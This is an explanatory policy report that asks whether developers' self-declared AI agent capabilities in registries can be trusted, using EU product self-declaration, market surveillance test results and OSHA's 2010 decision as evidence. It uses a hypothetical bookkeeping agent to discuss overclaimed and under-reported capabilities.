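# Can self-declared AI capabilities be trusted when developers register their agents?

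## What a self-declaration is and what registering an agent involves

An agent registry is a directory of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. An entry typically gives the agent's identity, its owner, an address where other software can reach it, and a list of what it can do. This list is called a capability declaration, and it mostly comes from the developer. People and software use the directory to choose an agent for a job and to decide how much access to give it.

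Product safety law has relied on suppliers' own statements for decades. In the European Union, a company can sell an electric kettle without outside approval if it tests the product and signs a statement that the kettle meets the rules. Public inspectors have tested many products sold this way, so there is evidence on how often such statements are true. How much of that evidence applies to AI agents depends on what kettle makers and agent developers each promise.

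### Who vouches for a product

An attestation is a statement, based on some review of evidence, that a thing meets stated requirements. Specialists sort attestations by who makes them. In first-party attestation, the supplier vouches for its own product. *Product Compliance Resources*, from the compliance firm ProductIP, uses "first party attestation" and "self declaration" interchangeably; the formal name is a supplier's declaration of conformity. In second-party attestation, the buyer checks the product, for example by sending an engineer to the factory before placing an order. Third-party attestation, or certification, comes from a body with no stake on either side. The Blue Guide, the European Commission's official handbook on product rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), states that this body must be independent of the maker and must have no interest as a user of the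 product.

EU law also has a hybrid, in which a manufacturer may sometimes use its own in-house testing body. That body must do nothing except conformity assessment, stay independent of the sales, design and production departments, and pass the same accreditation as an outside laboratory. The Commission's reason is that the manufacturer may be the only one who knows how to test a new and complex product. AI developers could make the same argument about their models.

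### The European route, in order

EU legislators choose from eight assessment procedures, modules A to H. Module A, "internal production control", is pure self-declaration. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014) covers electrical equipment such as kettles. Under it, the manufacturer "ensures and declares on his sole responsibility" that the product meets the requirements.

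EU product law sets only broad "essential requirements", and European standards bodies work out the technical detail in harmonised standards. If the maker follows the standard, authorities presume that the product conforms. The maker may ignore the standard, but then has to show that its own solution is good enough. The European Commission, in *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2016* (2016), notes that this more often than not means bringing in an outside body. This division of labour dates from 1985. Before that, authorities wrote the technical detail into law themselves, usually because they did not trust companies to be rigorous about health and safety. The Commission also remarks that product liability law made it easier for authorities to accept the maker's own declaration. Injured customers could sue, so the declaration was never the only safeguard.

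The next step is testing. According to the European Commission's *Introduction to conformity assessment and conformity assessment procedures* (2009), a self-declaring manufacturer carries out all the checks an outside body would have done. It can pay a laboratory to run them but remains responsible for them.

The results go into the technical file. For electrical equipment, this file contains a description of the product, design drawings with explanations, a risk analysis, a list of the standards the maker applied in full or in part, the results of design calculations, and test reports. It must exist when the product goes on sale, and the maker must keep it for ten years. If the maker redesigns the product, the file must cover every version and explain how to tell them apart, because the Commission wants inspectors who are checking an older version to have the documents for that version.

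An authorised person then signs the declaration of conformity, which identifies the product and the manufacturer, names the laws and the dated versions of the standards, and gives the signatory's job title. By signing, the manufacturer takes on legal responsibility for the product's compliance. In Britain, which kept the EU rules for electrical goods in its own law, the government's guidance on the *Electrical Equipment (Safety) Regulations 2016* (2025) gives a maximum penalty of two years in prison.

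After signing, the maker puts the CE mark on the kettle. The Blue Guide calls the mark "a key indicator (but not proof)" of compliance. According to the Product Compliance Institute, in *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025), consumer organisations have long worried that the public takes the mark for a certificate of quality. An outside body's number appears beside the mark only if that body took part in the production phase, so a kettle that nobody outside the company has examined can carry the same unnumbered mark as a product whose design an independent body approved.

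The steps so far happen before the sale and mostly inside the company. Outsiders can test the declaration mainly through market surveillance, in which public authorities check products already on sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires some business established in the EU to hold the declaration and be able to produce the technical file. Authorities check documents and, where appropriate, examine products physically or send samples to a laboratory. They must choose what to check by risk, taking account of the hazard, the company's record and consumer complaints. This targeting is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but the failure rates inspectors report therefore do not describe the whole market.

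The budget is small. Ashton (2026) reports in *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that 102 products were checked per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. For a population of about 450 million, that is about 46,000 products. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports in 2024, down from 203 in 2022, because the number of parcels had risen sharply. In September 2026 the Commission was preparing a law that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a surveillance fee and centralise enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026).

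### Which products may use it

Module A suits products that are simple to design and manufacture and pose a low risk to the public. The Commission advises legislators to pick the lightest procedure that still protects people, and to add outside scrutiny as risk and complexity rise. Module A2 keeps the self-declaration but adds product checks at random intervals by an accredited in-house body or an outside one. Module B requires an outside body to examine the design or a specimen before production, and module G requires one to verify every unit.

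Some EU laws also rule out Module A and require assessment by an outside body where no harmonised standard exists, or where the maker has not applied it. This restriction matters a good deal for AI. A self-declaration is a claim to have met a requirement, so if the requirement is vague, the maker decides both what it means and whether the product meets it.

### A bookkeeping agent in a register

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with ordinary web services, which wait for a request and answer it. An agent can start actions on its own, keep a long-term memory, adapt to its context and create subordinate agents. The paper compares five registry designs. One, the MCP Registry, is a central list of servers that give AI systems access to tools. Another, from a protocol called A2A, has each provider publish an agent card at a standard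 location on its own website, so there is no central list. The card is a machine-readable file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. A third, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, is a directory for use inside companies.

Larkbook is a hypothetical agent built by a small firm. It reads invoices, matches them to bank payments and posts entries to a client's accounts. Banks export their data in dozens of untidy formats, so the developer also gave Larkbook the ability to write and run short programs to clean it up. Its registry entry might look like this.

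| Field | Larkbook's entry | Kind of statement | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Fenwick Software Ltd | Identity | Company records, control of the web domain |
| Address | A location on Fenwick's domain | Identity | Send a request and see what answers |
| Underlying model | A named commercial model | Composition | Hard from outside; needs Fenwick's records |
| Skill | Matches invoices to payments in any currency | Ability | Run it on test accounts with known answers |
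| Accuracy | 99% of entries correct | Ability | The same, with a large enough sample |
| Running code | Not listed | Ability, by omission | Try to make it run code |

Identity is comparatively easy to confirm. The MCP Registry, for example, accepts entries only from publishers who sign in through the software platform GitHub, and a publisher who wants to use a company's domain in a name must first prove control of that domain. Other designs add cryptographic signatures, which expose any later tampering with an entry. Without such protection, a criminal could rewrite a competitor's card, and Singh and colleagues treat tampering with advertised capabilities as one of the central problems of trust. But a signature shows only that Fenwick wrote "99% of entries correct" and that nobody has altered the claim since, and it would be just as valid if the true figure were 90%.

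### Two ways to be wrong

Fenwick could misdescribe Larkbook in either direction. Overclaiming means declaring more ability or quality than the agent has, usually to win business. Under-reporting means declaring less than it has, usually by omitting a dangerous ability. If clients demand a security review for any agent that runs code, or a register attaches duties to such agents, Fenwick saves money by not declaring that Larkbook runs code.

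A kettle maker is tempted to overstate how safe a kettle is but has little reason to hide what it can do. The product evidence is therefore probably more useful for understanding overclaiming than under-reporting.

The two errors are also discovered in different ways. A client whose accounts don't balance will complain, and complaints are one of the things that lead inspectors to a product. No client complains that the bookkeeping agent can do more than its developer declared. But under-reporting is easy to prove once somebody looks. One successful run of a program proves that Larkbook can run code, while one bookkeeping mistake is almost no evidence against a claim of 99% accuracy.

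Either error can occur because Fenwick lies, makes a mistake (such as copying last year's entry after adding the code tool), or tests weakly and reports the result in good faith. Weak testing can produce overclaiming, for example if Fenwick tried only tidy invoices in euros, but it is a particular problem for under-reporting, because it is hard to show that an agent cannot do something. Suppose Larkbook would succeed at some harmful task, such as breaking into a badly protected server, in one attempt out of 50. If Fenwick tries ten times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. Fenwick would need around 150 attempts to push that chance below 5%, and this assumes that it prompted the agent in the right way. Using prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and a developer who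 does too little of it will honestly report a weaker agent than the one it sells.

The causes need different remedies. Penalties deter lying but do little for a firm that doesn't know its declaration is false; that firm needs a prescribed test. The technical file helps an inspector tell these cases apart, which the registry entry alone does not allow. If Fenwick's file contains a log of Larkbook running code and the entry omits that capability, the firm knew or should have known that its declaration was false. If the file contains no such test, the firm's testing was inadequate.

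### Why a kettle is easier to declare

Larkbook's ability depends on several things that can change separately, some of them outside Fenwick's control, whereas a kettle's properties are in the kettle itself.

The underlying model belongs to another company. In comparable situations, product law requires a manufacturer that relies on others for design or production to have proof that it is fully informed of any changes they make. A small firm renting a model over the internet may struggle to get that proof. Tools matter as much as the model. Larkbook can run a program on the client's data if it has the code tool, but can only describe the program otherwise. One of the registry designs, the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, at least separates an agent's skills from its dependencies and has room to record the models, tools and data sources it needs. Prompts are a third variable. Fenwick might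 instruct Larkbook to run code only for cleaning bank data and then declare only that use, but the declaration would describe an instruction, which a cleverly worded request may get past.

The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) requires manufacturers to keep series production in conformity as designs and standards change. A large enough change to a product already on the market legally makes it a new product, which needs a new assessment. According to the law firm Cooley (2022), a modification meets the EU test only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee and also changes the nature of the hazard or raises the risk. Somebody must then supply the product or put it into service. This test works tolerably for refurbished appliances but is harder to apply to agents. If Fenwick swaps in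 a stronger model, Larkbook's name, owner and address stay the same, but any of its abilities may change, including ones nobody has tested. Fenwick could also argue that it had foreseen "model upgrades" from the start, and so never trigger the test. Ashton reports that the Commission's own evaluation found that the framework concentrates on the moment of first sale, even for ordinary goods.

The hardest problem is probably the missing standard. The Commission made the whole approach conditional on the product area or its hazards being suitable for standardisation. Engineers can agree on how hot a kettle's handle may get, but it is much less clear what an agent must do to pass as able to "do bookkeeping", and often there is no agreed test for what an agent with a code tool could do if misused. Standards also take a long time to develop. A political deal of June 2026 lets the Commission write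 substitute specifications for some products without first asking the standards bodies, but only as a last resort, and the power lapses after 48 months. Under Module A's criteria, a version of Larkbook that only matched invoices might just about qualify for self-declaration, but it is hard to see how the version that runs code would.

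## What European inspectors find when they test self-declared products

Public authorities across Europe regularly work together to test one kind of product at a time. They agree on a list of tests, and each authority buys samples from shops and websites in its own country. An accredited laboratory tests the samples. The authorities check the warnings, markings and instructions themselves, because these must be in the local language. They then rate how dangerous each fault is and decide what to do about the seller. Most of the published numbers come from two series of these joint tests organised by the European Commission, Joint Actions on Compliance of Products (JACOP) and Coordinated Activities on the Safety of Products (CASP).

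### Radio-controlled toys

For the 2025 JACOP campaign, authorities in 13 countries bought 88 radio-controlled toys for children aged 3 to 14, including cars, boats, walkie-talkies and electronic pets. A maker that follows the harmonised standards can declare such a toy compliant without any outside check, so most of these toys probably reached the market on the maker's declaration alone. According to the European Commission's *Radio-controlled toys tested for signal interference* (2026), 53 of them (60%) failed the laboratory's interference tests. The main causes were spurious emissions, which are signals outside the frequency band the toy needs, and transmitting too strongly in a particular direction. Such interference can disrupt other equipment, including navigation and safety equipment.

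| Type of toy | Samples | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled vehicles | 50 | 36 |
| Boats and trains | 16 | 16 |
| Walkie-talkies and smart toys | 16 | 14 |
| Radio toys outside the 2.4 GHz band | 6 | 3 |

These failures add up to 69, which matches neither the 53 toys that failed on interference nor the 71 that failed in some way, so the breakdown is only a rough guide to which types did worst. Inspectors also found faulty warnings, markings or instructions with 61 of the 88 toys, which is 69%, although the European Commission gives the figure as 63%.

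In total, 71 toys (81%) failed the laboratory tests, the paperwork check or both. If the figure of 61 paperwork failures is right, 43 toys failed both, 10 failed only in the laboratory and 18 failed only on paperwork.

Cheap Chinese imports can't explain all the failures. Only about a third of the toys came from China, and the rest came from the EU, the US, the UK and Taiwan. Even if every Chinese toy failed, roughly 42 of the other 59 must have failed too. The average price was 40 euros, and inspectors bought two-thirds of the toys online.

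By June 2026 the authorities had banned sales of 22 of the toys and asked the businesses behind seven others to change or improve them. They had also entered 58 in a database that lets inspectors in other countries see the results, and investigations were continuing.

### Dangerous products and faulty labels

Other campaigns have produced very different numbers, partly because "failed" can mean anything from an electric shock to a missing postcode.

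Travel adaptors are close to the worst case. In the European Commission's *Travel adaptors*, 58 of 73 failed at least one electrical or mechanical test. On some, a user could touch the live pins. Others had missing or useless shutters, so a child could push a metal object into the socket. But no harmonised standard covered these products, so the inspectors chose an international one. The simple adaptors in the sample also fell under general safety law, which requires no declaration of conformity. Of the universal adaptors, which did need a declaration, 27 of 36 failed.

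Activity toys did even worse. The European Commission's *Toys (Indoor climbing toys, Swings and Activity towers)* covers 89 of them, 74 of which failed laboratory tests. In all, 77 had at least one fault, and authorities rated 50 of those as a high or serious risk.

In several other campaigns, most of the faults were on the label. The European Commission's *CASP2022 Final Report* says that 20 of 145 toys with magnets failed in the laboratory, but 80 failed once inspectors counted warnings, markings and instructions. In the Commission's *Electric toys*, 25% of 130 toys failed the tests and 52% failed the label checks. Laboratory faults can be serious even when they are rare. Only eight of 94 plastic toys contained too much of a dangerous chemical, but inspectors rated all eight a high or serious risk.

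The best results come from household and industrial equipment with efficiency ratings. European Service Network's *Tests of fridges show positive results* (2026), a press release written for the European Commission, reports on 18 fridges from 14 brands. Three failed at first, but two passed after further checks, and inspectors could not reach a verdict on the third. In the Commission's *JACOP 2024 Final Rapport de projet*, all 17 electric motors met the efficiency rules, although 15 lacked required product information. The Commission's *Air conditioner tests show good results, and some concerns* (2025) reports that all 14 models met the efficiency requirements, but three fell short on ecodesign or labelling.

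| Campaign | Samples | Failed technical tests | Failed in any way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity toys | 89 | 74 (83%) | 77 (87%) |
| Travel adaptors | 73 | 58 (79%) | 64 (88%) |
| Radio-controlled toys | 88 | 53 (60%) | 71 (81%) |
| USB hubs | 78 | 29 (37%) | 41 (53%) |
| Electric toys | 130 | 25% | At least 52% |
| Toys with magnets | 145 | 20 (14%) | 80 (55%) |
| Chemicals in toys | 94 | 8 (9%) | 35 (37%) |
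| Fridges | 18 | 0, with 1 undecided | 2 (11%) |
| Electric motors | 17 | 0 | 15 (88%) |

The fridge tests also suggest that makers use the margin of error in their favour. Declared ratings often sit on the border between two energy classes. A fridge declared as class E may measure as class F, but the declaration is still legally true if its energy consumption is within the 10% tolerance that the rules allow. If a register of AI agents allowed a margin on accuracy claims, developers would probably use it in the same way.

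An efficiency rating can still be inaccurate, however. Nine of the ten solid-fuel boilers in the 2024 campaign failed, and repeat tests did not change the results. The authorities asked the makers to correct their declared values. Inspectors can also check clothing labels directly against the product. Intertek's *EU market surveillance finds high non-compliance* (2026), from a company that sells testing services, summarises a Commission campaign in which 37% of 132 garments had the wrong fibre content on the label.

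### Whether bad paperwork predicts a bad product

Checking a document costs much less than testing a product, so it matters whether checking the document can replace the test. EMC ADCO's *Report on the 14th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2022) covers 78 USB hubs, the small boxes that add extra ports to a computer. EMC ADCO is the working group of national authorities that police electromagnetic interference. Of the 44 hubs with a correct declaration of conformity, 37 (84%) met the emission limits. Only six of the 20 hubs with a faulty declaration met them, as did five of the 13 whose declaration the authorities could not obtain.

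The totals from other campaigns allow a similar comparison. The European Commission reports that of 80 small electric heaters, 43 failed the tests, 27 failed the label checks and 50 failed at least one of the two, so 20 must have failed both (43 + 27 − 50).

| Campaign | Technical failures where paperwork was faulty | Technical failures where paperwork was in order |
|---|---|---|
| USB hubs (declaration only) | 22 of 33 (67%) | 7 of 44 (16%) |
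| Travel adaptors | 56 of 62 (90%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Radio-controlled toys | 43 of 61 (70%) | 10 of 27 (37%) |
| Small heaters | 20 of 27 (74%) | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Activity toys | 57 of 60 (95%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |

In all five campaigns, products with faulty paperwork had a much higher chance of being faulty themselves. The most likely explanation is that a firm that never learned the rules gets both the paperwork and the product wrong. But in some categories good paperwork was weak evidence of a good product, since more than half of the activity toys with correct labels still failed.

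Faulty labels or documents were also a poor guide to test failures in other product groups. Sixteen of 44 gas cartridges in the 2024 campaign had faulty labels or documents, yet all 39 that the laboratory could test were technically sound. Among shop and jewellery scales sold online, only four of 16 had faulty markings, but 13 of the 14 with test results failed. A register's operators could use the same kind of check as a simple first screen, for instance by rejecting an agent card that contradicts itself, but they would need to know how well the screen works for agents before relying on it.

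Compliance was lowest for the technical file. Authorities requested it for 29 of the USB hubs and found it compliant for eight. Many of these firms had signed a declaration but could not produce proper evidence for it.

### Known brands and unknown sellers

On a hopeful reading of these results, established companies tell the truth and the failures come from anonymous traders. The evidence on this is indirect because the campaigns rarely sort their results by the maker's reputation.

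Online purchases do fail more often than shop purchases. Across the 2024 campaign, 23% of samples bought online met every requirement, compared with 39% of those from physical shops. Among activity toys, 57 of 62 online samples failed in the laboratory, compared with 17 of 27 from shops. The failure rates for travel adaptors were closer, at 83% online and 79% in shops. The European Commission's *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances* covers 104 products, of which 49 bought online and 37 bought in shops failed. Since at least 49 were bought online, at most 55 came from shops, so at least two-thirds of the shop purchases failed too.

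The inspectors found no correlation between price and compliance among the USB hubs, which cost from 1.82 to 189.99 euros. The European Commission also warns that expensive and widely recognised activity toys are not necessarily safer. The fridges are the best evidence for the hopeful reading, but they also differ from toys in having a single well-defined test that makers expect inspectors to run.

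The most alarming figures on unknown sellers come from their competitors. For *The online toy safety gap* (2025), Toy Industries of Europe, the trade association of established toy makers, bought toys from sellers outside the EU on seven platforms, including Amazon Marketplace, Shein and Temu, and sent 70 of them to an accredited laboratory. It reports that 96% broke EU rules and 86% had safety problems. The association has an obvious interest in this result, and the study's design made it more likely. The buyers excluded branded toys, so the study cannot show that branded toys are any better. They also chose ten toys because they looked identical to ones that had failed a year earlier, and all ten failed again. Without those ten, the rate of safety problems is 50 of 60, or 83%.

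The study's details are more useful than its percentages because anyone can check them against the documents. One seller's web page showed test certificates for a novelty light-up thumb, but the test report covered a different product from a different factory. Another toy came with a declaration of conformity dated November 2020 that cited a 2021 version of a standard. The declaration listed more than 50 item numbers and left out the electrical safety standard, which the toy then failed. These sellers had apparently learned that platforms and customers want to see a certificate but don't read it.

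Customs officers inspected 20,000 toys and small electronic items that sellers outside the EU had shipped directly to consumers, and more than half broke EU product rules, according to the European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026). A laboratory tested a selection of them and found 84% of those dangerous. The checks ran from April to June 2025 and concentrated on Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon, which account for more than 90% of small parcels entering the EU, according to Agence Europe's *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages* (2026). Many of the breaches were paperwork faults. Austria checked 69 toy orders, and 78% failed, mainly for labelling faults, according to *Europe-wide customs inspection campaign on toy imports from third countries* from BAVG, the Austrian consumer health office.

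### Why these rates do not describe the market

In the European Commission's 2024 results, 268 of 407 products failed. Authorities chose the samples in advance, mostly on the basis of risk, and the Commission states that the results do not represent the single market statistically. These findings therefore do not show that most self-declared products in Europe break the rules.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 10% of the products in some category look suspicious, perhaps because the seller is unknown or the label has spelling mistakes. Of these, 60% would fail a test, against 5% of the rest. The true failure rate is

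0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 5% = 10.5%.

An authority with money for a few dozen tests sensibly draws 80% of its samples from the suspicious group. It will find a failure rate of about

0.80 × 60% + 0.20 × 5% = 49%.

The authority did its job well, since it found far more bad products per euro than random sampling would have. But nobody can calculate the market-wide rate of bad products from the 49% without knowing how common suspicious products are. If they made up 40% of the market, the market-wide rate would be 27%, and the campaign's figure would still be 49%.

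Customs data show the same effect. Il Sole 24 Ore's *By 2025 97 per cent of parcels in the European Union* reports that officers inspected 387,588 items in 2025 and refused entry to 15% of them. In a special operation on toys and electronics, the laboratory found 84% of the tested items dangerous. Refused entries and dangerous test results are different measures, but much of the gap probably comes from who selected the items and how.

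Longer lists of requirements also raise failure rates, because a product fails if it breaks any one of them. If a product had to pass 12 independent tests and had a 5% chance of failing each, 46% of products would fail at least one. Authorities also choose product categories they already suspect, which raises the rates further. Rates can vary widely between campaigns. In a 2020 campaign, 43% of outdoor play equipment failed the physical and mechanical tests, about half the 2024 figure for activity toys, though the mix of products was somewhat different. Inspectors test only selected requirements, which lowers the rates. In the 2024 toy campaign, they agreed to leave out chemicals.

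The USB hub campaign is the closest thing to a random sample. To get the broadest possible view of the market, its organisers asked for "quasi-random" sampling across the whole price range and all countries of origin. Of the hubs tested, 37% exceeded the emission limits. If the 78 samples had been drawn fully at random, they would put the true rate between about 26% and 48%. The figure counts a popular model the same as an obscure one, however many of each are sold. The inspectors also made no allowance for measurement error, so some of the failures may have been borderline. Still, the result suggests that the main claim in the self-declaration for an ordinary, cheap gadget may be wrong about a third of the time.

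Estimates for other sectors are lower but less reliable. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2017), which accompanied a proposal to tighten enforcement, cites studies from 2009 that put non-compliance at 10 to 20% for products under the ecodesign rules and at 5 to 10% for gas appliances. In the European Commission's *Two-thirds of gas appliances fail EU checks* (2026), by contrast, 54 of 74 barbecues, stoves and camping cookers (73%) failed. Targeting probably explains a large part of the difference, since the market may have worsened in 16 years but is unlikely to have worsened by that much.

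### Few inspectors and sellers they cannot find

A false declaration has consequences for a firm only if somebody discovers it and can hold the firm accountable. The 2017 assessment found poor prospects for both. The reporting countries had at most half an inspector per million inhabitants. Among the authorities that supplied figures, the total budget fell from 133.4 million euros in 2010 to 123.8 million in 2013, and at least 12 countries said that a lack of resources had affected enforcement. Inspection has not kept up with trade since then. Il Sole 24 Ore's *At the border* reports that customs checked 65 of every million imported items in 2025, a lower rate than in 2022 or 2024.

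Powers to punish also varied widely. Thirteen member states let their authorities in 14 or more product sectors impose fines without going to court. Only one let them shut down websites across a similar range of sectors. In the Commission's public consultation, 9% of respondents thought that market surveillance deterred rule-breaking to a significant extent, and 46% thought it did not deter it at all.

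Respondents to the consultation also gave their views on why products fail. A third named unwillingness to comply as the main reason, and 27% named ignorance of the rules. Only 10% mainly blamed ambiguous or overly complex rules. These are opinions, some of them from businesses that may be biased against their competitors, but they suggest that lying and honest error are both common.

Sellers abroad are the hardest to deal with. In the same consultation, 65% of authorities said they did not know how to identify and contact businesses outside the EU, and 59% said that the businesses they did contact did not reply. About half said that even firms in other EU member states ignored their requests for documents. In 2015, only around a third of the dangerous products that the EU reported to China were traceable enough for the Chinese authorities to investigate.

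EU law now requires many products to have a contact in Europe, but this is only a partial remedy because a name is easy to supply. Toy Industries of Europe found that eight of these "responsible persons" were the contacts for 38 of the 70 toys it tested, and that all 38 had safety problems. The identity fields in an agent register are therefore worth confirming, because every penalty for a false capability claim depends on reaching the person who made it.

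### The case for letting makers declare

Despite these results, the EU has kept self-declaration. In its *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022), the European Commission reviewed the product rules as a whole, except for market surveillance, because lawmakers had already reviewed and replaced those rules. The Commission praised the underlying approach as flexible because it leaves the technical detail to standards, so legislators don't have to rewrite the law each time technology changes and companies can bring out new designs quickly.

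Scale is another argument for self-declaration. Around 1.2 million businesses in the EU manufacture industrial products, and requiring outside approval for every kettle and cable would be expensive and would delay honest firms along with dishonest ones. On this view, the failures are due to weak policing, and the remedy is more inspectors. The 2017 assessment partly supports this, citing an earlier evaluation that described market surveillance as the weakest part of the system. It also summarises research that attributes much of firms' compliance to goodwill and reputation, which last only while honest firms believe that cheats get caught.

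The defenders can also point out that products that need outside approval fail too. EU law requires an outside body to examine the design of a gas appliance before sale, yet 73% of those in the 2025 campaign failed. Of the 54 failures, 23 were for missing documents or markings, and authorities rated 37 a low risk. Child car seats need official type approval, and 11 of 12 failed in 2024. But all seven dental implants, which also need outside approval, passed their laboratory tests. Some of the failing products had perhaps never been submitted to an approval body, and inspectors picked them because they looked doubtful. So the campaigns cannot show whether outside certification would have produced fewer failures than self-declaration. That would take random samples of comparable products sold under each system.

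Neither system solves a problem that inspectors found with lifeboats in the 2024 campaign. All six boats held certificates under the international lifesaving code. Inspectors tested whether they would stay stable when lightly loaded with people sitting off-centre, a situation the code did not properly cover, and five failed. The authorities plan to report the gap to the International Maritime Organization, which writes the code.

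## Why the US workplace safety agency refused self-declaration in 2010

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety, lets employers use most electrical equipment only if an independent laboratory has approved it. The European Commission asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations instead, as Europe does for most of the same goods. OSHA therefore had to compare self-declaration directly with third-party certification, which nobody can do from the European test campaigns. It refused the request and gave its reasons in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010).

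In the American system, an approved laboratory tests a sample or prototype and then licenses the manufacturer to put the laboratory's mark on the product. The laboratory also inspects every factory that makes the product, usually two to four times a year, and OSHA audits the laboratories annually. The laboratory may rely on the manufacturer's own test results if it is satisfied that the manufacturer can test properly. A manufacturer may therefore run the tests under either system, but in America an outside laboratory decides whether to accept the results and continues to inspect the factory.

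### The Commission's case

OSHA had already dropped one proposal for self-declaration in April 2007. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2008), the call for evidence that came before the 2010 decision, describes the proposal, which a trade association made in 2005 for computers and similar equipment. The association calculated a defect rate of 0.2% for US computer products. But American workplaces could only use mains-powered computers that a laboratory had approved, so the figure was not evidence about self-declaration. The evidence on the other side was no better. A laboratories' association reported that half of all IT and office equipment failed when makers first submitted it, but did not explain its survey methods.

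The Commission revived it within months as a trade issue. It argued that ordinary electrical goods pose little risk, and that accidents usually come from live wires and neglect rather than faulty products. It relied on manufacturers' technical files, and on liability and consumer law, to control that risk. The Commission maintained that European workers were at least as safe as American ones, so compulsory certification was an unnecessary cost. It put that cost at 1.3 billion euros a year for European exporters, but gave no basis for the figure.

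*Response to the Request for Information* (2009), by the European employers' confederation BusinessEurope, reports that one member company had paid up to 25,000 euros to have an outside laboratory test a single new television model. Companies that test in-house can also start while they are still designing the product, which matters for electronics that sell for only a short time.

US law put the burden of proof on the Commission, so nobody had to prove that certification was better. OSHA could change its rule only if substantial evidence showed that self-declaration would give workers "a high degree of protection". It looked for that evidence in injury statistics and in the workings of the system itself. OSHA stressed that it was not calling self-declaration inadequate for Europe's own purposes.

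### What the injury statistics can show

OSHA compared electrical injuries at work in the United States and Europe in 2005, the latest year with figures for both. The US figures cover private-sector employees who missed at least three days of work, and the European figures cover workers who missed more than three.

| Injuries in 2005 | US | US rate per 100,000 workers | EU | EU rate per 100,000 workers |
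|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical injuries from equipment | 510 | 0.46 | 1,584 | 0.87 |
| All contact with electricity | 1,960 | 1.76 | 5,510 | 3.01 |

OSHA listed the problems with this comparison. American statisticians survey employers, while European countries use insurance claims or employers' reports, which they adjust for unreported injuries. The categories may not match, since the European one covers electrical problems "due to equipment failure" and the American one covers any contact with current from a machine, tool, appliance or light fixture. The number of workers covered by the European figures is also unclear. OSHA used the highest estimate, 183 million, which favours the EU. The lowest, 106 million, would raise the European equipment rate from 0.87 to 1.49. Most importantly, neither side's figures measure injuries from products that break the rules. OSHA nonetheless thought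 that a European rate nearly twice the American one was a reason for caution.

Even that conclusion may be too strong. The European rate was 1.9 times the American rate for equipment and 1.7 times for all contact with electricity, which includes sources such as overhead lines. If equipment certification explained the gap, the gap should be much wider for equipment than for electricity in general. The similar ratios suggest that most of the gap comes from something broader, such as working practices or the way each side counts injuries.

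The Commission's numbers were no stronger. It submitted records from selected hospitals in six countries, covering about 956,000 injuries, and estimated that at most 1,243 of these involved nonconforming electrical products. The Commission treated this as a tiny share of all injuries (about 0.13%), but OSHA called it a substantial number. Neither interpretation is much use without a comparable figure from a country that requires certification.

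Supporters of self-declaration also relied on a graph showing that deaths from electrical accidents fell faster in Germany than in the United States. Both lines start at 100% in 1960, so the graph does not show how many people died in either country. A country that started with far more deaths per person could have improved faster and still been more dangerous. OSHA added that the graph did not separate deaths by cause and that its source was hard to obtain.

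OSHA concluded that nobody had submitted valid statistics showing that self-declaration was low-risk. Commenters agreed that no data existed, in America or Europe, to show whether certified equipment was safer than uncertified equipment. BusinessEurope had consulted the European Commission and its own member companies, and conceded that statistics linking accidents to non-compliance did not seem to exist.

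### Whether the system gives assurance

OSHA objected to the system itself mainly because authorities check products only once they are on sale, which it considered too late. Nobody has to confirm beforehand that the maker is competent to test, and the maker profits if the product passes. Regular factory inspections aren't required either, so nobody has to check whether later units match the one the maker tested. OSHA gave little weight to liability law because it applies only after somebody is hurt and foreign makers are hard to sue.

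OSHA cited two European test campaigns as evidence that these gaps matter. In one, 162 of 226 portable lamps failed a technical requirement, and 74 had serious hazards. (OSHA later describes the 74 as nearly half of the lamps tested, but they are about a third of those tested and nearly half of those that failed.) In the other, inspectors found 58% of 210 extension cords dangerous enough for a sales ban or recall. Several commenters objected that inspectors had picked these products because they expected problems. OSHA replied that this "misses the point", since self-declaration had let significant numbers of bad products reach the market, whatever the overall failure rate.

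That is good evidence against the claim that such products never reach the shops. It doesn't show that certification works better, because OSHA had no similar test of certified lamps on sale in America. Its staff had reviewed product recalls and found none that resulted from improper testing by an approved laboratory, but such a review misses faults that nobody reports. OSHA also counted 60 American recalls of IT and related equipment between 2003 and March 2009, some after reports of electric shocks and burns. It cited these to show that such equipment can be harmful, but they also show that dangerous products reach a market where certification is common.

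Underwriters Laboratories (UL), one of the approved laboratories, reported that products failed when first submitted at rates from 14% for fire protection equipment to 45% for lighting. From these rates, UL estimated that at least a fifth of the products it saw would have gone on sale with faults if it had not examined them. The Commission reasonably replied that these were often prototypes, and that a self-declaring maker would also test its prototypes and fix what failed. OSHA answered that the Commission had no data showing that makers would do this as well as outside laboratories. UL had not explained its methods either, but OSHA accepted its figures as an illustration of the risk. OSHA was stricter with the evidence for changing the rule, partly because the law required it.

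Both sides cited the same fatal accident. BusinessEurope could find only one death in Europe from a non-compliant electrical product, a steam iron that killed someone in Greece in 2005. An outside body had certified the iron, but the maker then changed it during production. BusinessEurope took this as evidence that certification does not guarantee safety, while OSHA thought it showed why somebody has to keep inspecting the factory. OSHA's reading seems more useful for AI agents, because a developer can replace an agent's underlying model the day after a test.

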